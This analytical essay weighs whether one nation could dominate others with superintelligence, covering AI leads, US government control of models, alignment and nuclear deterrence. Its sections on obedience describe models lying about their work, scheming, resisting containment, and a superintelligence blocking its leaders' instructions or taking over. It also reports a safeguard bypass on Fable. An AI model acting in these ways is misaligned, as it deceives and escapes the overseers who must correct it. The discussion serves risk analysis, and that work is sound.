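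Computing power could matter more once AI does the research, because it would then determine the size of the workforce. In Ord's equation, AI labour is C multiplied by A, so a country with seven times the computing power could run seven times as many equally efficient AI researchers. With the invented value of 0.7 for λ, its research would go about four times as fast. This is probably the best reason to think the American lead could grow, but it assumes that the United States pools its computers. In 2026 they are divided among several competing companies, which use many of them to serve customers.

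### What a lead of a few months is worth

METR's time horizon is one way to convert months into a measure of capability. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers time human experts on many tasks and estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the METR study that gave the 27-hour figure, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

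If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a nation with a lead of m months is 2^(m/3.6) times as capable as its rival. The table shows this ratio at that pace, at half that pace and at twice that pace.

| Lead | Doubling every 7.2 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 12 months | 3.2 | 10 | about 100 |

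An intelligence explosion could therefore make a lead much more valuable without making it longer. Suppose the leading nation triples its pace of research by automating it, and its rival, three months behind, does the same three months later. In those three months the leader makes nine months' worth of progress at the old pace. Once the rival speeds up too, it is still three months behind, but the gap is now a factor of about 5.7 instead of 1.8. The factor then stays the same unless progress accelerates again or levels off.

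A factor of ten on this scale means that, on the kinds of tasks that METR tests, one country's AI can complete tasks that take people ten times as long as those the other country's AI can complete, with the same 50 per cent success rate. It would not make the country ten times as powerful. A lead of 93 days appears as a difference of about 8 per cent on Raschka's index, while a lead of three months appears as 80 per cent in the table. Neither number predicts how many submarines a navy could find or how many voters a government could persuade. Those depend on sensors, weapons, people's willingness to listen and how many copies of the AI a country can run.

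The weaker side's absolute capabilities also matter. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, the open Chinese model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, on the web browser Firefox. The model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. A country that far behind could still do serious damage to the leader. But a small lead could be decisive if it let one side find a critical weakness and fix its own systems before anyone else knew.

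### How rivals catch up

Publication is the simplest way for a lead to shrink. In 2017, Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google's competitors built their products on it. Releasing a model's weights shares even more, because others get the finished model without paying to train it. As long as Moonshot and Amazon keep releasing their weights, any country with enough computers can have a model within three to six months of the best publicly available ones, even if it does no AI research of its own.

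A company can also copy a rival's stronger model through distillation, which means asking that model a very large number of questions and training its own model to give similar answers. In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. Distillation is much cheaper than original research, but it requires access to the stronger model and works better for matching that model than for surpassing it.

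Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage could also make any advantage short-lived. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, so it fits on a portable hard drive. The atomic bomb is a partial precedent. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from stolen designs. But if the leader is producing a much better model every month, a stolen copy soon becomes outdated unless the thief also has the computing power and the methods to improve it.

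### How a leader might hold on

Secrecy can block several of these routes at once. Companies already protect their research methods. Anthropic, for example, said its redactions to METR's assessment targeted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company that keeps its best model for internal use also prevents distillation, because outsiders never see the model's answers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is much easier to see when the data include unreleased models. The real gap between the two countries could therefore be larger than the public gap of about three months, or smaller if Chinese companies are holding back more than American ones.

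A company that keeps a model secret gives up revenue that would pay for more computers, and its competitors at home can win its customers with slightly weaker models. A government could order all its AI companies to stop releasing their best models, but thousands of employees would still know how the models worked, and some would take that knowledge to new jobs.

The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips to China. These restrictions are easier to enforce than a ban on ideas, since chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Even so, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Stewart also cites research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Controls could therefore slow China considerably, although they also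 give it a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

None of these measures stops a determined rival from reaching superintelligence later. A country that is a year behind can go through the same loop a year later, knowing that it works. If there is a ceiling on what AI can do, both countries will eventually reach it. To stay ahead indefinitely, the leading nation would probably have to use its head start to hold others back, for example by sabotaging their data centres or threatening to attack them.

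## Who would direct a superintelligence built in one nation

Private companies build the most capable American AI models, and the US government is one of their customers. If one of these companies built a superintelligence, American law would apply, but the president and Congress would not automatically decide what the system did. Whether the nation controlled the system would depend on who made that decision and whether the system carried it out.

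### Government, company or faction

The extreme scenario assumes government control, in which officials decide who may use the system, what they may do with it and what goals its developers train into it. A company could also keep those decisions to itself, and the government could then tax and regulate the company but not give it orders. If the company used a superintelligence to dominate a society, its own government might be the first to lose power, and calling the result domination by a nation would be misleading. A faction could also take control, such as a president's inner circle or a few executives and engineers acting without their colleagues' knowledge. The faction would have to overcome opponents at home before it could do much abroad, so this arrangement leads most directly to the domestic version of the scenario. A later section covers AI-enabled coups.

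Foreign governments may not distinguish between a superintelligence controlled by a company and one controlled by the company's government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The military researchers treated the abilities of DeepMind, a London company that belongs to Google's parent, as an extension of American state power. A rival government that thinks this way might attack a company's data centre to stop a government that had no control over the company.

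### The orders of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), telling agencies to design a voluntary framework for checking powerful models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing.

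Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Anthropic had just released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), complying meant switching off both versions for all customers. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

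This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Rozenshtein thought the department had most likely relied on its power to impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation, a power it had previously used to block sales of advanced chips to China. The legal basis is shaky in one respect, since it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

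The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports a different explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

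Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

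Other companies soon came under pressure too. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, notes that the administration had still not published its framework by mid-October. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

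Think tanks on the American left (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*) and right (Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done*, 2026) agree that the scheme is not really voluntary. They are probably correct, since a company that has watched a rival's best product disappear overnight has good reason to ask before releasing its own. But unlike a normal licensing system, this one has no published standards that an applicant can meet.

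These events are strong evidence of government power over access to a model. With one letter, officials took away a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The events are much weaker evidence of power over a model's goals, because nobody in the government is known to have told Anthropic or OpenAI what goals to train into a model. The new filter is the closest example, since Anthropic changed how its product behaved to get it back on the market. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a company's revenue could demand political concessions in the same way.

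The June framework also has a gap that matters for superintelligence, because government access comes before a release and a company could avoid it by keeping its best model for internal use. A government might then have little power over the model doing the company's research, even if it had great power over the models people can buy.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes an earlier dispute over what the government could do with a model it already had. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop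 all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces operate, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, later said Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Anthropic replied that it left military decisions to the Pentagon, but that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision. It also argued that existing surveillance law was written without AI in mind, so restricting the military to "lawful" uses would be a weak limit.

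On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for saboteurs, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. In August, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, although the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Soon afterwards, Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

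Anthropic's refusal shows that an American company can resist its government and win in court. But its restrictions were only written terms. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, and it cannot alter or shut down a model the Pentagon has already deployed. A government that obtained a superintelligence on these terms could break its promises without the developer knowing.

The government could also turn to other suppliers, and Hegseth said none of them had raised such concerns. If one company had the only superintelligence, the government would have no other supplier to turn to. The company could then bargain much harder, and the government would have a much stronger reason to use the law to take the system. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts have not decided whether the act could compel a company to supply a model on the government's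 terms, let alone to train one with different goals.

### China's position

Chinese law gives officials more say over what a model tells people. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. But making a chatbot avoid forbidden subjects is much easier than making a superintelligence pursue a government's goals. The rules also exempt systems that companies do not offer to the public, which leaves a gap much like the American one. That gap may matter less in China, because the Communist Party has other ways to influence a company's internal work.

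China presents itself abroad as an opponent of AI domination. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the government opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements are consistent with Rendall and colleagues' doubts about whether China has joined the race. But a country that was behind and wanted its rival to slow down would also benefit from making them, so they are weak evidence of what China would do with a lead.

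### Whether the system would obey

A superintelligence might not do what a government wants, even if the government has full legal control of it. Developers train a model on examples and reward behaviour that looks good to the people or programs grading it, rather than writing its goals in directly. A model that has learned the intended goals can behave exactly like one that has learned only to get good grades, until it meets a situation unlike its training. Making sure that a system has the intended goals is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it.

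The problem is especially serious for the extreme scenario, which assumes both advantage and control, because a greater advantage makes control harder. A system that could outwit foreign armies and intelligence services could presumably outwit the officials supervising it. If a government told it to protect the country from attack, it might conclude that future leaders were likely to give it worse instructions, and prevent them from giving it any. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence outside human control could itself end up at the top of the new hierarchy, which would be a catastrophe but not one directed by any nation.

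Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more optimistic. In Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that current models have "bounded misalignment". They misunderstand instructions, cut corners or lie about their work, but these failures relate to the current task and don't serve a hidden long-term plan. If that remains true, developers can use one model to watch another without much fear that the two will conspire. Barak accepts that more capable models could begin to scheme. He also expects misalignment to grow or shrink as AI helps build its successors, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed the same.

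An outside review was less reassuring than Barak's argument might suggest. In October 2026, METR reviewed the section on misalignment in Anthropic's risk report and tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. Its main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. METR did not think that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training justified the conclusion, and it was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The review therefore gives little support to anyone hoping to control a superintelligence, whose capabilities would by definition not be limited in this way.

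Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Outsiders cannot examine the models or the tests, so the report is better evidence of what employees fear than of how dangerous the models are.

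A government might not need perfect obedience from a superintelligence. Dictators have ruled for decades through officials who lied to them and stole from them. A superintelligence that followed most orders and failed in harmless ways could still remake a society. But the government would have to rely on it before knowing whether its failures would be harmless, and some leaders would find that too frightening.

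### Models that refuse

A well-aligned model could also obstruct the scenario if its developers had trained it to refuse certain orders. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. The January 2026 version tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons that because soldiers and officials have sometimes refused to join a power grab, AI that takes over their work should be able to refuse too.

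Barak thinks this approach is "doomed to fail" as the main defence. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to a neighbour, but a model in a classified facility has only the information its operators give it and may not recognise that a task is part of a coup. Military users also need systems that behave predictably, so Barak expects strong pressure to give them models that refuse less. He also objects on moral grounds that a company that designs its AI to leak secrets or defy a government is making a decision that belongs to voters. He would rather give legislatures, courts, journalists and citizens powerful AI of their own, so that they can keep up with an executive that uses it.

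To guard against foreign domination, Patell and Guest propose that American developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The modest version of this rule would mainly signal American intentions. Under the ambitious version, no American AI would ever help destroy another state's independence, even if its operator ordered it to. Neither version would do much to protect people in the United States, because a model that followed the rule might still help a government remake its own society.

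Whoever trains a model can change either kind of rule. Patell and Guest acknowledge that people with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. Another country would find it very hard to verify that the United States had no secret model that lacked such a rule. A model that refused to design a weapon might still help with ordinary science that made the weapon possible, or help build a successor that would not refuse.

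The rules could still make a takeover harder. Patell and Guest suggest that the government publish its procedure for changing a specification, audit any removal of the rule, and let as few people as possible use the altered model. Anyone trying to remove the rule secretly would need the cooperation, or at least the silence, of engineers and auditors. These measures protect better against a faction than against a united government, which could change the procedure first.

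### Whether a nation would want to dominate, and how it could show restraint

A government able to dominate other countries might not want to. Remaking a foreign society is expensive and makes enemies, and a country far ahead in AI could become extremely rich through trade. In context, the phrase "our global AI dominance" in Trump's June order means leading in the technology, not ruling other countries. America's behaviour during its nuclear monopoly, which the next section discusses, is a partial precedent for restraint.

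Fear might be a stronger motive than greed. A leading nation that sabotaged its rivals' data centres to protect its lead could go on to demand inspections, a friendlier government and eventually different schools, all in the name of security. The Allies used similar reasoning in occupied Japan, where they changed the textbooks and constitution partly to prevent another war.

A leading nation with no plans to dominate others would want its rivals to believe that, because frightened rivals might attack while they still could. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince them. Public promises are easy to make, and a superpower that no longer needed other countries could break them with few consequences. Intentions can also change. A restrained president may lose the next election, or may think differently once domination becomes easy.

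A leading nation cannot prove its good intentions by spending money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding an attack is worth 10 to any leading nation, and that an aggressive one would gain another 100 by crushing its rivals later. A restrained nation would pay up to 10 to be trusted, but an aggressive one would pay up to 110, so it could match anything the restrained nation was willing to spend. A penalty for breaking a promise of restraint works better, but here it would have to be larger than 100.

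One way to create such a penalty is for a country to let another hold something it values. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a state with a superintelligence might be able to take the chips back by force, or be so rich that losing them would not matter. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to anything like this today.

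Congress could act sooner by demanding a say before any first strike, but it would have to word the requirement carefully. A 2014 war powers bill would have covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that were expected to last more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours, so the same wording might not cover it.

The United States can more easily convince rivals of its restraint if they are unsure that it will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. A government that is sure of this may accept a terrible risk to prevent it. A government needs much less reassurance if it thinks such an advantage may be impossible, or if it expects to catch up within a few years. If it expects to catch up, the United States only has to keep its promise of restraint until then.

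## Whether a lead could overcome other nations' armed forces

A leading nation that wants to remake a foreign society against its will usually has to overcome that society's armed forces, and perhaps those of its allies. With a large enough lead in AI, it could probably defeat most of the world's armies. However, nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a government that can destroy a few of an invader's cities can make invasion disastrous for the invader even if its own army would lose.

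### The case for an overwhelming advantage

Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The two sides had similar numbers of troops, but the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. *Situational Awareness* attributes the result to better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth technology, none of it especially mysterious. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade, which would leave every country without them hopelessly outclassed.

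He thinks this advantage would defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. Better sensors would find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, and tiny drones would slip across the border to sabotage its nuclear forces. Hacking might shut down its command systems. Missile defences would stop whatever was left, because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A superintelligence might also invent methods nobody has thought of yet.

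Mass production could matter more than clever design. According to ScienceBlog, a RAND report compared drone forces using a mathematical model from around the First World War and found that a large swarm of cheap drones would beat a smaller number of better ones. In Lanchester's square law, the best-known model from that period, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. A side with three times as many drones wins if the enemy's are less than nine times as good. This helps a leading nation that has robot factories, and also a rival that is behind in AI but ahead in manufacturing, as China is in small drones.

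### Why a small nuclear arsenal protects a country

A country has a secure second strike if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a surprise attack. The United States spreads its weapons among silos, bombers and submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy say an attacker could take this ability away by destroying all the weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to launch, or shooting down the missiles in flight.

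The political scientist James Fearon makes the fullest case that a lead in AI could not overcome other nations' armed forces. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on its allies and the size of its army and economy. North Korea has 7 per cent of the United States' population, 2 per cent of China's and a tiny economy, yet neither country could safely invade it. American superiority has not persuaded Kim Jong Un to stop developing nuclear weapons either. So even an enormous economic boom from AI would not by itself let a leading nation conquer a nuclear-armed one.

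To overcome other nations' armed forces, the leading nation would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon doubts it could have either. A first strike would require thousands of steps to go right at the first attempt, against an opponent that could add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a frightened country could smuggle nuclear weapons in beforehand or send them by sea. Russia has already developed a nuclear-armed torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

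Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction won by the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. Remaking a whole society threatens its government's survival, and a government will usually risk more to survive than a foreign power will risk to remove it. His argument is therefore strongest against such an attempt, and weaker for disputes over an island or a trade concession.

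A disarming strike can fail even if each target is very likely to be destroyed. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has to destroy 100 launchers and submarines and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100. Aschenbrenner supports his case for missile defence with Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles and drones. That was a great success against conventional explosives, but the same rate against 300 nuclear warheads would let about three through.

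A first strike and a missile shield work much better together. If the strike left only five warheads, a shield that stopped 99 per cent would stop all five about 95 per cent of the time. Fearon mostly assesses the two separately, which makes nuclear deterrence look somewhat safer than it is. But if a submarine escaped the strike, it could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, and the same shield would stop them all only 13 per cent of the time.

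Submarines are very hard to find because the ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the other side could jam the sensors or play recorded submarine noises to mislead them. Winter-Levy cites one specialist who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least another 20 years. But submarines have been temporarily vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, its tracking was never reliable enough for a president to risk American cities on finding every submarine.

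### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Fearon writes that if a superintelligence can do anything at all, no policy could protect against it and debate is pointless, so he asks what it could not do. It could not break the laws of physics, for example by sending a signal faster than light. It also could not foresee a choice that depends on chance. If a general tosses a coin in private to decide where to attack, no computer elsewhere has the information to predict the result. Wars and other complex events depend on so many small causes that nobody could collect enough information to forecast them exactly.

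Fearon also cites the RAND researchers Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, who discuss limits from physics and computational complexity. Some problems require so many steps that no possible computer could finish them. In a 2023 book on AI and nuclear war, Geist argued that combining sensor data well enough to locate every weapon may be such a problem, even for a quantum computer.

A superintelligence could still do a lot despite such limits. If it couldn't predict which of two roads a missile truck would take, it could watch both. Many problems that are intractable in theory also have good approximate solutions. Delivery companies, for example, plan routes every day without finding the best possible one. But a solution that finds 98 per cent of an enemy's warheads, though good enough for most purposes, would be useless for a first strike because the enemy could retaliate with the rest.

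The strongest of these limits is probably that a first strike can't be tested in advance, because this affects politicians as well as machines. Simulations rest on assumptions about the enemy, and an attacker learns which were wrong only after it has attacked. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. That could change if the system had been right about everything else for ten years, but that record still wouldn't test its claim about the weapons.

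### Whether AI could make deterrence too expensive

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, a country that tries to defend itself will run out of money before its enemy does. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the enemy still pays $1 million for each missile, defending becomes cheaper than attacking. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A leading nation could then afford to watch the oceans, build interceptors and improve its missiles all at once. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, and leaders might be less reluctant to attack if a strike would kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

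The tenfold saving looks optimistic. Part of Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper materials, parts and physical labour. Pimpale replies that parts are expensive largely because of the engineering and testing behind them, and that military suppliers also pay for security clearances and paperwork.

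The argument also requires the rival's costs to stay high. A country six months behind in AI would soon have cheap automated engineers of its own, and it would need to keep only a few weapons safe. The argument therefore works best for a lead of several years. Even then, the rival would see the leader deploying satellites and interceptors and could build more missiles, try to sabotage the leader's AI or propose a treaty. Pimpale admits that the leader would have little reason to sign one.

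Deterrence also has to withstand methods nobody has thought of yet. In 1930, a careful officer could have explained why no single aircraft could destroy a city, and would have been right about every weapon then known. This is a good reason to reject Fearon's confidence that AI will not undo the nuclear revolution. But it doesn't make a disarming strike likely, since unknown inventions could also help the defender. How quickly a new method appears matters more, because Fearon's countermeasures take time to build. A sudden breakthrough in hacking might leave no time to build them, whereas even a superintelligence would need time to manufacture and launch new satellites and interceptors.

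### Coercion, and countries without nuclear weapons

A leading nation might get much of what it wanted without invading anyone. Pimpale thinks a country able to win almost any nuclear war would have enormous leverage without firing a missile. Winter-Levy is more doubtful that coercion would work while deterrence holds, noting that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little influence over matters Moscow considers vital. But the leading nation could make its demands one at a time, each too small to be worth a nuclear war.

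Nuclear weapons are also a poor defense against subversion. No government would bomb a foreign city because anonymous accounts had turned its own citizens against one another, especially if it wasn't sure who ran the accounts. Fearon considers this kind of subversion a greater danger than conquest, though he thinks it would produce distrust and division rather than obedience to one master. A later section covers AI and public opinion.

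Most countries have no nuclear weapons. Some thirty of them, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, rely on an American promise to defend them, which wouldn't protect them if the United States were the attacker. Fearon accepts that a country with better AI could take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground, but a country with neither advanced AI nor nuclear weapons can't rely on that advantage.

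For such a country, the military part of the extreme scenario is quite plausible. The country's best hope might be protection from another nuclear power, or nuclear weapons of its own. If it lost, the invader would still have to govern it. In 2003, American forces reached Baghdad in about three weeks, but they stayed in Iraq for more than eight years and lost nearly 4,500 people without creating the stable, friendly country that Washington wanted. An invader with an army of robots would have one less reason to withdraw, because fewer of its own people would die. A country's nuclear weapons are aimed abroad, so they would not protect its people from domination by their own government.

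### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but this fell far short of letting it dominate other countries. The Soviet Union still installed communist governments across Eastern Europe, and in 1948 it supported a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though they weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. He got around the blockade by supplying the city by air. Stalin also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspections were working. The monopoly was still valuable because it probably made Americans more willing to promise to defend Western Europe, where they had few troops.

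Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Truman's government never adopted the idea, partly because it had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. In May 1949, a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the country surrender. The Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe, and the bombing might make Soviet citizens more determined to fight.

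Officials also had moral and political objections to preventive war. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of 1950, rejected it partly because most Americans would find an unprovoked attack unacceptable. Officials had also expected the American nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. In the summer of 1949, weeks before the first Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

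The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that being able to destroy a country is very different from being able to control it. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might be able to patrol streets, run ministries and be copied at will, unlike the few bombs the United States had. But the American lead in nuclear weapons lasted years, compared with a few months in AI today, and it still produced very little obedience. American restraint may also have had more to do with the United States than with monopolies in general. American voters had just been through a world war and wanted their soldiers home, and nobody knows what Stalin would have done if he had got the bomb first.

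### Sabotaging a project before it succeeds

A rival that doubts its deterrent could try to stop the leading nation from building a superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this and call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one country made a bid for a monopoly, others would first spy on the project, then covertly disrupt its training runs, then attack it openly through computer networks, and finally bomb its data centres. Because every country would expect this, none would make the bid. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a country strikes first to prevent a danger that may never come, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under nuclear deterrence.

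A rival can stop a project only if it knows about it. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres much more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek's efficient R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. A government that misses such a breakthrough may act too late, while one that mistakes an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence may start a needless war. The CIA's error about the Soviet bomb suggests that such mistakes would not be rare.

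Rivals would also need to know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that AI advances in small steps, none of which resembles a nuclear launch. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and that such research would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They add that deterrence often works without precise limits. For example, nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be for the United States to respond with nuclear weapons. But deciding when to act would still be difficult. Claude's share of Anthropic's AI research rose rapidly during 2026, and although the company had not crossed the red line, a Chinese official watching this could reasonably wonder whether to wait for 50, 90 or 100 per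 cent.

The critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide easily underground, that security at most AI companies is poor, and that a few broken links in the chip supply chain could cause long delays. These claims are compatible, because a rival could probably delay a project by some months, which might be enough to catch up, but would struggle to end one for good.

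Escalation is the most serious problem. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese government might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI*, by two of Rendall's co-authors (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), adds that better security could eventually make covert sabotage impossible and leave missile strikes as the only option. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the situation is dangerous but blame the race itself. They think frightened states would attack each other's projects anyway, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make those attacks rarer and less severe.

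This is a fair defence of warnings and inspections, but it gives little reason to think the threat of sabotage would stop a determined leader. States might also fight over an advantage that does not exist. Rendall and colleagues warn that, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, two governments could each enter a war expecting to win.

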